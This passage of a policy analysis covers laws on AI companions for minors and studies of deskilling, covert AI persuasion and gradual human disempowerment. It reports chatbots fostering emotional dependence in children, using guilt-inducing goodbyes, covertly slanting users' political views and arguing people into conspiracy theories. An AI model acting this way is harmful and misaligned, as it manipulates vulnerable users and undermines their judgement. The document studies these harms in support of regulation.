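| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | A procedure for responding to suicidal users; break reminders and limits on sexual material for known minors |
| Australia's industry codes | In force since March 2026 | Age checks to keep sexual, self-harm and similar material from minors |
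| GUARD Act, US Senate | Introduced October 2025 | A ban on AI companions for minors; age verification |
| SAFE KIDS Act, US Senate | Introduced June 2026 | A federal framework for child safety, privacy and parental control |
| Kim and Husted's bill, US Senate | Introduced July 2026 | Parental safeguards; a ban on encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children |

SB 243 lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. But its extra protections for minors apply only if the company knows that a user is a minor, so, like COPPA, it gives companies a reason to avoid finding out. Companies that use age prediction will find it harder to deny knowing.

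In August, a Senate committee advanced children's safety proposals that cover chatbots as well as addictive design (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). The House's rival package already faced uncertain prospects in the Senate, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Meanwhile, states have continued to pursue their own safeguards (PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026)). Pennsylvania's House passed a children's chatbot safety bill in September, although a leading Republican called it invasive (Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026)).

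In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and argues that many copy ineffective social media rules, such as age verification and blanket bans. She prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. The first results from Australia's social media ban support her doubts about bans. But a rule limited to documented harms would leave out emotional dependence in children, because researchers have barely begun to study it.

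### Deaths as the trigger

Judging by the timing, governments and companies seem to have responded more to deaths than to research. The first version of the OpenAI and MIT trial came out in March 2025 and had no comparable effect. The Raine family sued on 26 August. On 11 September the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test and monitor companions for harm to children. Five days later, Garcia and Raine's father testified in the Senate. OpenAI introduced parental controls before the end of the month. Senators introduced the GUARD Act in October, and a day later Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors.

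Early drafts of California's SB 243 addressed a slow harm. They would have required companies to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a technique that slot machines use to keep people playing. Legislators removed this provision but kept the procedure for suicidal users. The day Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors off companion chatbots that could foreseeably prioritize agreeing with a child over accuracy or safety. He feared it would effectively ban minors from using chatbots.

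Laws and company decisions that follow deaths can also reduce slow harm. Character.AI closed its open-ended chats to minors after lawsuits over suicides, and this also ended any emotional dependence the chats were creating, at least among the minors it correctly identified. The reminders every three hours may also help a little, though TikTok's 60-minute prompt barely reduced use.

These laws mostly don't cover emotional dependence on its own. SB 243 allows a chatbot to tell a 14-year-old every night that it misses her, as long as the company follows the rules on suicide, sexual material and reminders. *What Parents Can See* points out that content filters and age checks cannot catch this kind of reliance, because no single message has to be harmful. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act comes closer to covering it by listing certain interactions with AI among features that can encourage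 compulsive use.

From July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but not how many children talk to a companion for hours a day or have stopped seeing their friends. The FTC's inquiry could produce some of that information, since the agency asked companies how they measure harm. The FTC began a similar inquiry into social media and video services in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

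## The EU KIDS Act proposal

On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would extend rules designed for social media to AI chatbots. Unlike the first laws on AI companions in California and New York, it treats emotional dependence itself as a harm. In May the EU still had no legal framework specifically for AI companions, and very few countries had proposed legislation on them, according to Negreiro and Anaç (2026) of the European Parliament's research service.

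### The special panel's report

In March 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asked Jörg Fegert, a child psychiatrist, and Maria Melchior, an epidemiologist, to lead a panel on child safety online. The panel of academics, parents, young people and others met three times by mid-June, and the co-chairs presented their own conclusions in July. Their recommendations are not binding, as IAPP's *A view from Brussels* points out.

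*Child safety online* (Fegert and Melchior, 2026) recommended an EU-wide age limit of 13. Younger children would have no unsupervised access to social media and other risky services, including AI companions (MLex, 2026), until companies showed that these services were safe by design. Member states could set higher limits for teenagers.

The co-chairs call the risks to children's physical and mental health extensive and mention lost sleep, less sport and less time with other people. They do not claim to have settled the dispute over cause. They write that age limits "may be a necessary precautionary step" and that the same feature can affect children differently depending on their circumstances.

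Fegert and Melchior also accept that most children get around bans. *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban*, in The Parliament Magazine, quotes a warning that strict limits can push children towards less regulated services. Fegert and Melchior still recommend a limit because they expect it to change what families regard as normal. Their example is the ban on corporal punishment in countries such as Sweden and Germany, where attitudes took more than a generation to shift. But attitudes may have been changing there already, and there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without the bans. They add that some children have left social media and now have more time for sport and friends, although most children in eSafety's Australian survey reported little or no change in their offline activities.

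### Shifting the burden of proof

Fegert and Melchior write, "The burden of proof needs to be on providers, not regulators, parents and children." AK Europa's *Protecting minors online* welcomes the idea because regulators and civil society would no longer have to prove harm. If nobody can show whether a service is harmful or safe, the company would have to keep children out, whereas a regulator that had to prove harm would have to leave the service alone.

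No company can prove that its product does no harm, so someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable. If the limit were 0.05 standard deviations, a company would need to randomly assign about 6,300 teenagers to use its service and 6,300 not to use it to show that the harm is below the limit. A regulator would need the same number to detect a harm of that size. Even if the service were harmless, the trial would have a one-in-five chance of failing to show that its harm was below the limit.

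Few services could meet such a standard, so a temporary age limit would probably become permanent. If companies only had to show they had switched off autoplay and similar features, many could comply within months, but nobody would learn whether children were better off.

The Commission's proposal is closer to the easier standard. Technology companies would have to prove their services are safe by design, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* (2026). In practice, they would have to follow design rules, establish users' ages and, in some cases, assess risks. A company that follows the rules could still offer teenagers a product whose long-term effects nobody has measured.

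### The age limits

News reports differed on the age limits. Two days before the proposal's publication, TechSpot's *The European Union wants to ban chatbots and online games for kids* (2026) described a draft that would also have kept under-15s off chatbots and games. LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* reported a blanket ban on social media accounts for under-13s. Article 6 of the published text sets a general limit of 15 for accounts on social networks and video-sharing platforms, with exceptions for younger children. Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* explains these exceptions in detail.

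| Age | Social networks | Video-sharing platforms | AI companions and chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | No account | From age 3, limited access through a parent's account, only on services designed for young children | No limit under Article 6; design rules apply |
| 13 and 14 | Restricted account that a parent sets up and supervises | Same as for social networks | Same as for under-13s |
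| 15 to 17 | Own account; design rules apply | Same as for social networks | Same as for under-13s |

Parents of 13- and 14-year-olds would approve new contacts. These children could use each service for up to an hour a day, a limit their parents could shorten but not extend. Younger children on video platforms would have the same one-hour maximum, with search and recommendations switched off, and the company would first have to publish a risk assessment. Under the KIDS Act, teenagers could open an account without permission at 15, but in Germany existing privacy law would still require their parents to consent to the use of their data.

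The age limit of 15 applies to services with risky features, such as livestreaming to an open audience, contact with strangers, recommendations based on profiling, or design that encourages heavy use. These criteria partly address the French judges' complaint that a ban covered services regardless of their features. But Dreyer points out that every large platform meets at least one of them and that small or new services get no exemption. A hobby forum that recommends threads from outside a user's subscriptions might be covered. Non-profit encyclopaedias, educational services and open-source platforms are exempt. Messaging apps are also outside the proposal, although contact with strangers there exposes children to many of the same risks. As in Australia, children could still watch videos without an account.

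Companies would have six months from the date the rules apply to find out which account holders are under 15. They would then have to deactivate every account whose owner's age they could not establish. They could skip the check only if they were highly certain that the owner was old enough, for example because the account was very old or had a credit card attached. This would close a gap seen in Australia, where companies left many existing accounts unchecked.

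### Rules for design and enforcement

The design rules cover games, app stores, AI companions and general chatbots as well as social media. Article 9, for example, would prohibit social networks and video platforms from using designs that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive use by minors, including autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks. Many of these measures were already in the Commission's voluntary guidelines under the Digital Services Act (DSA), and the proposal would make them binding.

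Galissaire explains that companies would have to apply the design rules to every user unless they had established that the user was over 18. This would reverse the incentive under COPPA, because a company that did not know a user's age would have more duties rather than fewer. The proposal also limits chatbots' memory for minors, so an adult might have to prove her age to keep a chatbot that remembers her.

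The DSA's regulators would supervise social media, games platforms and app stores, and the AI Act's regulators would supervise chatbots. A chatbot inside a social network could therefore involve both sets of regulators, as well as the data protection authorities. Fines could reach 6% of revenue, according to IO+'s *Meta, OpenAI face crackdown under new EU Kids Act* (2026), published just before the Commission presented the proposal. The DSA has the same maximum.

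### No minimum age for chatbots

The Commission was stricter than its panel on social media, choosing a minimum age of 15 instead of 13, but more lenient on AI companions, which the panel wanted to put behind the same age limit. Many children under 13 already use chatbots. In June 2026 YouGov surveyed 970 French children aged 11 to 17 for interface, a think tank. Galissaire (2026) reports in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* that 40% of the 11- and 12-year-olds used general-purpose AI at least weekly, compared with 26% according to parents. Among AI users in this age group, 14% said they confided in it. If the sample was spread evenly across ages, fewer than 40 children said this, so the figure is only a rough guide.

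There is a reasonable case for leaving chatbots open to these children. Many use them for homework, and Australia's experience suggests that a ban would not keep most of them out. But an 11-year-old who confides in a chatbot would then have little protection beyond the design rules.

### Article 14 and emotional dependence

Article 14 covers AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use, and applies the same duties to both. This is sensible, since most people who turn to AI for company use a general assistant. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, describes the main duties:

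- **Dependence:** Companies must avoid features and behaviours that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".
- **Memory:** By default, a chatbot may not use information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, except where safety requires it.
- **Assessment before release:** Companies must assess the risks before they put a chatbot on the market.
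- **Post-market monitoring:** Companies must keep checking for risks after release, unless they are micro or small enterprises.

Social networks, video platforms and games could not switch on a built-in chatbot automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it. They would also have to let minors opt out easily.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv. But Roeingh points out that the proposal's text leaves companionship legal and restricts designs that turn it into dependence.

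Much depends on how courts interpret the word "likely". Suppose one minor in a hundred becomes dependent on a chatbot within a year. Dependence is unlikely for any particular child, but if a million minors use the chatbot, about 10,000 will become dependent. A company could cite the risk to each child to argue that its design is not likely to create dependence, while a regulator could cite the total to argue that it is certain to. The proposal would address slow harm much better if courts accepted the regulator's reading. Age also matters, because the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

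It is also unclear when a chatbot simulates a relationship. Consistently warm and agreeable replies can do so even if the chatbot never calls itself a friend. Roeingh sees a gap because such replies can result from training, which Article 14 does not expressly mention. The gap may be small, since a duty to avoid certain behaviour applies whether the behaviour comes from training or from a company's instructions. But changing what a model learned in training is harder than deleting an instruction, which a company can do in minutes.

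### A companion that remembers a lonely child

Roeingh gives the example of an AI companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed her, and promises always to be there. When she feels misunderstood, it encourages her to come back and talk. A kind aunt might say all of these things, and a filter that checked each message for harmful content would let them through.

Suppose the child is 12 and talks to the companion every night for three months. At first she tells it about quarrels with her friends. Later she tells it about them before speaking to her friends, and by the third month she has stopped trying to make up with them because the companion is easier to talk to. No single message caused this, and Roeingh, citing the Commission's staff analysis, describes it as a problem that may become apparent only across many innocuous interactions.

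Article 14's memory rule would normally stop the companion in this example from mentioning the previous day's loneliness. The other messages would be unlawful only if the way the companion simulates a relationship was likely to create dependence, so a regulator would have to examine the whole series. An inspector could much more easily identify a companion that acts upset when a child leaves, calls itself irreplaceable or discourages her from seeing her friends, because an afternoon of test chats could reveal that behaviour. The proposal is therefore likely to work better against crude manipulation than against a companion that is constantly kind.

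### Whether companies can test for dependence before release

A company could ask testers to say goodbye to its chatbot a thousand times and count how often the chatbot tries to make them stay. The company could also have another AI model play a lonely child over 90 simulated days. These tests would show how the chatbot behaves over time, but not whether a real child would stop seeing her friends.

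To find that out, the company would need a trial with children. Suppose a chatbot worsens teenagers' depression by 0.1 SD over a year, and the harm builds up evenly. After four weeks the effect would be less than 0.008 SD. By the sample-size formula, the company would need about 265,000 teenagers in each group to detect it, compared with about 1,600 in a year-long trial. But a year is a long time to delay a chatbot that the company may soon replace, and few ethics committees would let researchers assign lonely 12-year-olds to a product suspected of creating dependence.

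Shorter trials could still measure attachment directly, but a three-week test would have missed most of the increase in sadness about goodbyes in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment in that trial, so a company that reduced its chatbot's warmth from high to moderate to comply with Article 14 might increase attachment.

Assessment before release can thus catch manipulative features but probably not slow harm, so post-market monitoring is the more important duty. The exemption for small firms is a weakness because EU law generally counts a company as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, however many children use its app. Makers of new companion apps may often be exempt during the years when they could most easily change them.

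Companies would also assess their own products, and Meta's decision to end Project Mercury shows how a company can respond to an unwelcome result. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, wants someone independent to verify the protections (*Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act*, 2026).

There is little evidence about dependence in children, because the long studies of AI companions followed adults. The proposal therefore rests largely on precaution. Precaution more easily justifies a rule against guilt-inducing goodbyes, which few children would miss, than the limit on memory, which could remove something useful.

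### Whether a chatbot should forget

In Recital 32, the Commission justifies limiting memory on the grounds that a chatbot with lasting memory can collect sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time. The concern about sensitive information is well founded, since Hong reported that Character.AI planned to auction minors' chats during its bankruptcy.

There is less evidence that memory creates dependence. Memory plausibly makes a chatbot feel like someone who knows the user, but in Kirk's trial it did not make the chatbot more engaging or likeable. A child can get around the rule by repeating everything to the chatbot or by never closing the chat. It is unclear whether one conversation that lasts for weeks counts as a series of earlier interactions. If it does not, the rule may encourage very long chats, in which safeguards can become less reliable.

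Roeingh's main objection is that memory can also protect a child. If a boy mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday, a chatbot with no record of this may treat a worrying question on Tuesday as ordinary. The safety exception should cover this case, because the company can record a warning on Monday and use it on Tuesday.

The exception is harder to apply to a gradual decline. Suppose the boy never mentions suicide but sounds a little more hopeless each week. To notice this, the company would have to compare many ordinary conversations, none of which contains a warning. If safety justifies keeping all of them available to the chatbot, the memory rule will restrict very little; otherwise, the chatbot will miss the kind of slow change that Article 14 is meant to address.

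The company could separate the chatbot from the safety system. The chatbot would start each conversation without the boy's history, while a separate program looked for changes over weeks and alerted the chatbot or a human reviewer only when it found a serious one. As Roeingh describes it, the rule restricts the use of earlier information in later conversations, so this design might need the exception only for the alert. The design would also prevent the chatbot from using what he had confided earlier to seem closer to him. But the company would still hold a detailed record of his private life, and false alarms could make him stop confiding in anyone.

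New York has already adopted a similar limit. A law Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 restricts twelve categories of companion features for under-18s, including simulated emotions, flattery and the use of what a child confided earlier (Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). If the law survives any free speech challenge, it could provide early evidence on whether restricting the use of past confidences helps children.

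### Reactions and negotiations

The Future of Life Institute welcomes the decision to put AI companions and general chatbots in one framework, and says existing EU law does not adequately address emotional dependence or harmful replies in a crisis. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, had already complained in *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) of the AI Act's "feeble safeguards".

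Other commentators doubted that the EU needed another law. *Does the EU's special panel succeed in charting a third path*, published by Tech Policy Press before the proposal, argued that the Commission should first see how DSA enforcement and the planned Digital Fairness Act worked together. Waiting would have avoided some overlap, but the DSA was written for platforms and is poorly suited to private conversations with a chatbot.

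Industry groups responded to the panel's report by warning that age limits alone would not keep children off social media. Some critics of chatbot regulation object to much of what Article 14 tries to do. In recommendations for American lawmakers, Ambrose advises against age checks for all users, against promoting an "addiction" narrative and against making a scapegoat of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree. She prefers rules for conversations about suicide and a "child flag", which lets parents mark a device as a child's. The flag would spare adults from proving their age, but it would not protect children whose parents never set it.

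The Commission began collecting feedback on the proposal in the autumn (European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*), and the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text. Parliament may want stricter rules for AI companions. In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, it called for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent (European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*). An age limit for companions alone would require legislators to distinguish them from general chatbots, and Roeingh thinks that boundary would be hard to predict. The distinction hardly matters under the current proposal, because Article 14 imposes the same duties on both.

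## AI effects spread across a whole population

The laws and proposals on AI companions mostly protect minors. *Cognitive integrity is the next frontier in AI governance*, a July 2026 brief from the European think tank CFG, objects that users "age out of protection, not out of vulnerability". Adults who rely on AI may lose skills, change their opinions without noticing why, or lose influence over the institutions that govern them. All of these effects can occur without a victim who could sue or testify. Researchers have run experiments on skills and opinions, but the argument about institutions is still mostly theoretical.

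### Loss of skill

People learn a skill largely by doing the difficult part themselves. If a chatbot does that part, the pupil finishes the homework but may learn little from it.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Some pupils practised maths with an ordinary chat version of OpenAI's GPT-4, some used a GPT-4 tutor with instructions designed to protect learning, and a comparison group had no AI. The experiment ran over four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

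During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the comparison group, and those with the tutor did 127% better. The researchers then set an exam without the AI. Pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had one. If the comparison group had averaged 60 marks, the chatbot users would have averaged about 50. Pupils who had used the tutor avoided most of this harm.

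A teacher who saw only the practice work would have concluded that the ordinary chatbot was a great help. The same model did much less damage with different instructions, so the harm depended on the chatbot's design as well as on the use of AI. The trial was randomised, so the 17% is a measured effect, but it comes from four sessions in one school, and it is an extrapolation to say that a whole generation will learn less. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from June 2026, adds to the evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning. According to FutureEd, an education think tank, the paper does not settle how much students use AI for schoolwork or how much harm this does.

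Experts could also lose a skill they already have. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had just introduced such software, and counted only the examinations the doctors did without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

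At those rates, the doctors would find adenomas in 60 fewer of every 1,000 patients they examined without AI. If one of those patients developed cancer years later, nobody could tell whether the doctor would have found the growth had the software never been introduced. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so the drop may reflect the time of year or differences between the 795 patients examined before the software was introduced and the 648 examined after.

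A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
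| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. Afterwards they did about as well as before, once the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients.

The Polish study tested doctors who were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegian study tested doctors who had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that lost skill may return once the software is gone. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less when the software was on, a habit that might carry over to patients examined without it. Hospitals that buy such software usually mean to keep it, so the Polish study is closer to ordinary practice. However, a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that unaided detection rates did not fall while AI was in use, although the doctors were also gaining experience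 during those years.

The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a fairly large loss. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Individual results varied a lot, with one experienced doctor's rate falling from 36.1% to 28.5% and another's rising from 14.3% to 27.7%. It remains unclear whether experts lose skills, but there is stronger evidence that pupils can fail to acquire them.

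Chatbots still make mistakes, and a person who never learned a subject will find it hard to spot them. A lost skill matters little if the tool that replaces it is always available and always right. Few people, for example, regret that they cannot do long division quickly.

### Covert changes in opinion

Chatbots can change people's minds in an open argument. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI with professional canvassers and world championship debaters over 18,978 conversations and found that the AI was reliably more persuasive. It was also nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising money for a children's charity. Its advantage seems to come mainly from producing a lot of relevant information very quickly. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it.

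A slow harm would look different. A chatbot might slip a political slant into its everyday help, so that millions of users drift in one direction without ever having an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this directly by randomly assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- **Covert persuasion:** For eight weeks, a chatbot argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
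- **Ordinary chatbot:** Users had an unmodified chatbot for the same period.
- **Open persuasion:** Users had the unmodified chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 SD, or 21 points.

Other experiments suggest why the covert version was so weak. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot talked people out of conspiracy theories about as well when it announced that it would try to persuade them as when it didn't. It did much worse when the researchers told it to avoid evidence and reasoned counterarguments. The arguments seem to matter more than the secrecy, and a covert chatbot has few chances to make them if its users mostly want help with recipes and spreadsheets. Secrecy may still help a little, since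 *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people were less persuaded on British policy questions when they knew the chatbot's intent.

The result is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot could quietly transform its users' politics within a couple of months, but much weaker evidence about small effects. By the sample-size formula from the first section, researchers would need about 13,600 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.034 SD, though fewer if they adjusted for each person's starting opinion. The trial also covered only one policy and one custom-built chatbot, and models differ in how persuasive they are. In the experiments in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

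Whether a 1-point shift would grow over several years depends on how quickly the effect fades. If nothing faded, a year of covert persuasion would move opinion by about 6.5 points. But in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), only 36% to 42% of the effect of an open conversation remained a month later. If the effect of covert persuasion faded at that rate, the total would level off at about 1.2 points, however long the persuasion lasted. Both totals are extrapolations, and only a longer trial could show which is more accurate.

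Even a 1-point shift could matter if someone caused it deliberately. Suppose 50 million opponents of a policy use a chatbot that its owner has slanted in the policy's favour. A 1-point shift would win over 500,000 of them, enough to decide a close referendum. The chatbot in the experiment argued against whatever each user believed, so across a country, shifts in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

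An unintended slant looks less worrying than a deliberate one. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models instructed to argue for one side had a large effect on opinion, while models without such instructions had no detectable effect. The confidence interval for the uninstructed models excluded the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

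Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also points out that there is little sign of mass AI persuasion outside experiments, although every campaign and intelligence agency could use it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, doubts that persuasive ability will easily become real-world influence. One plausible reason, from Velez and colleagues, is that chatbots cannot force people into a political argument. The absence of visible cases is some evidence against large effects, but nobody would notice a 1-point shift without a study designed to find it.

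Surveys that record only which side people are on could miss a change in how confident they are. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but did not make anyone's beliefs stronger. Lower confidence might be good for someone who was too sure of a weak argument, but it could also make people less willing to vote or protest, which the experiment did not test.

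### Loss of influence over institutions

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system rebelling. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems need human work and thought.
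3. If AI takes over that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. Problems spread from one system to another. A company that grows rich from AI, for example, can use its money to shape the law and then grow richer.
6. If enough systems drift in this way, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. In the extreme case, they cannot secure food and shelter.

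The clearest example is AI's possible effect on the state. A government funded by income tax benefits when its citizens are healthy, educated and employed. It also needs people to staff its offices, courts and army, and those people can refuse orders. If AI companies paid most of the tax and AI did most of the state's work, a government would lose less by ignoring its citizens. Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

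Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would only move the problem, because citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depends on them. People also might not see a crisis coming, because the economy could grow quickly throughout. In one simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

Data support some of the premises. Workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. States funded by oil revenue offer partial evidence for the third step, since they tend to be less responsive to citizens whose taxes they do not need. But oil states differ from other countries in many ways, and the paper does not measure any loss of influence to AI so far. The later steps are arguments about what incentives would do.

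Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' theory leaves out conflict. In his reading, they describe feedback that worsens people's loss of influence but none that slows it, as if people would not form movements or fight back. This omission is serious because people who lose their jobs to AI would still have votes for some time, and politicians would compete for those votes. The backlash against social media also shows that societies react, though it took more than a decade to produce binding rules. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that protest works best while the state still needs the protesters.

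*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, guesses that such an outcome is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI or from a few people seizing extreme power. It also argues that handing decisions to aligned AI, which reliably does what people want, could be good because human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent. It adds that governments might be able to deal with problems as they emerge.

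The point about aligned AI is only a partial answer. A system can do exactly what a company or ministry asks while that institution serves the public less and less. Because of the control dilemma, governments can wait only if they will notice the problem while they still have the power to correct it. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and more empirical claims. That seems fair, because a theory of slow decline is hard to refute without a prediction of what should decline first.

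Suppose the officials in one office who decide on disability benefits overrule an AI's recommendation in 8% of cases one year and 1% three years later. Either the AI has improved or the officials have stopped checking. To find out which, a supervisor could plant a few recommendations with known errors and count how many the officials catch. If they used to catch 80% and now catch 30%, they have lost influence over the decisions they still sign.

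### Why these effects may go unseen

No one can recognise a decline without knowing the starting point. Kulveit and colleagues write that many of the systems they would want to measure have no external reference point. This problem is worse for some effects than for others.

| Effect | Measurement that would reveal it | Who collects it now |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of skill | The same tasks without AI, repeated every year | Exam authorities for pupils; Norway's colonoscopy registry for its doctors |
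| Change in opinion | Surveys of the same people over several years, with random assignment to different chatbots | Academic teams, for weeks or months at a time |
| Loss of influence over institutions | The share of major decisions that AI makes; how many planted errors officials catch | Statistics offices track workers' share of income; the measures of decisions are mostly proposals |

Norway's registry, Gastronet, recorded polyp detection before the trial began, so the researchers could use routine records as their baseline. Most professions have no similar records. A law firm that wants to know whether its junior lawyers reason less well than those of 2021 probably has no test results from 2021. Pupils do sit exams without AI, but exam boards often rescale grades each year, which can hide a general decline. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026)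 warns that armed forces could also miss small losses of human control until they had ceded authority. It suggests studies that track control over time, but these also need an early baseline.

Comparison groups are also disappearing. Facebook launched at one college after another, so researchers could compare colleges that had it with colleges that didn't yet, but the main chatbots reached most countries within a short time. If using AI lowers some skill by 0.1 SD, a region where 90% of people use it would average only 0.01 SD below a region where 80% do, and researchers would need about 157,000 people in each to detect the difference. People who avoid AI are also an imperfect comparison group, because they still read AI-written text and work with colleagues who use AI.

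AI products change faster than researchers can finish studying them. Bastani's team collected its data in autumn 2023, posted a paper in July 2024 and published it in a journal in 2025, by which time pupils had newer models than GPT-4. The Norwegian trial tested the second version of one company's software. It enrolled its first patients in November 2021, and its results appeared in June 2026. A finding about how people learn may well still hold after the model in the experiment is replaced, but a company can always reply that its latest product is different.

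Companies hold much of the information that could fill these gaps. A chatbot's maker can see how often pupils ask it for answers at home, which their school cannot. Anthropic has reported that many college students appear to use its chatbot Claude to get answers, according to FutureEd. Researchers would have to link such data to exams or surveys to learn what people can still do on their own, because the data only record what people asked for.

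User satisfaction, the measure companies can most easily collect, may be misleading. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied real chatbot use for signs that people were losing control over their own judgement, for instance by coming away with a distorted view of reality. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) reports that users rated conversations with a moderate or high potential for this above a baseline. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in experiments with 3,996 Americans. People a chatbot had argued into a conspiracy theory found it more informative, and trusted AI more, than people it had argued out of one. A later correction reversed the change in belief, but someone first had to know that a correction was needed.

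## Where the comparison between social media and AI holds and fails

Many people who want early rules for AI cite the history of social media. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* reports that Senator Blumenthal said "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and wants it to act on AI before the risks become real. His argument assumes that governments acted too late on social media and that AI is similar enough for them to repeat the mistake, but critics dispute both assumptions.

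### Lessons that advocates draw

Napoli and Adi (2025), in *On moving fast and breaking things.. again*, fault governments for putting innovation first in social media policy, relying too much on companies to regulate themselves and lacking a dedicated regulator.

If self-regulation was a mistake, we would expect companies to have kept profitable features until someone threatened to act, and the record mostly fits. YouTube turned off autoplay for teenagers just before Britain's Children's Code took effect, and Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors only after bereaved parents had sued. The case for a dedicated regulator is weaker. Australia has one, but children's use of social media barely fell in the first three months after its minimum age rule took effect. Britain's code came from a data protection regulator that also has many other responsibilities, yet companies made more changes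 in the year the code took effect than in any other.

Gaia Bernstein, a law professor, argues from the control dilemma that governments have only a short time to act. In an essay for After Babel, Jonathan Haidt's newsletter, Bernstein, in *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media*, writes that the business models of AI companions are still in flux and that children are less invested in them than in social media. TikTok's record in Europe supports the general point. It agreed to withdraw the rewards scheme in TikTok Lite, a new app, about four months after the Commission opened a case. The case against its main app is nearly three years old, and the endless feed is still there. (Points for watching videos are also harder to defend than a feed, so the age of the product may not be the only reason.)

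*From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) compares bans on AI companions for children to product recalls. The bans would end once companies had proved their products safe. But companies normally recall a product after someone has found a defect, so the comparison works better for chatbots that encourage self-harm than for emotional dependence in children, which researchers have barely studied.

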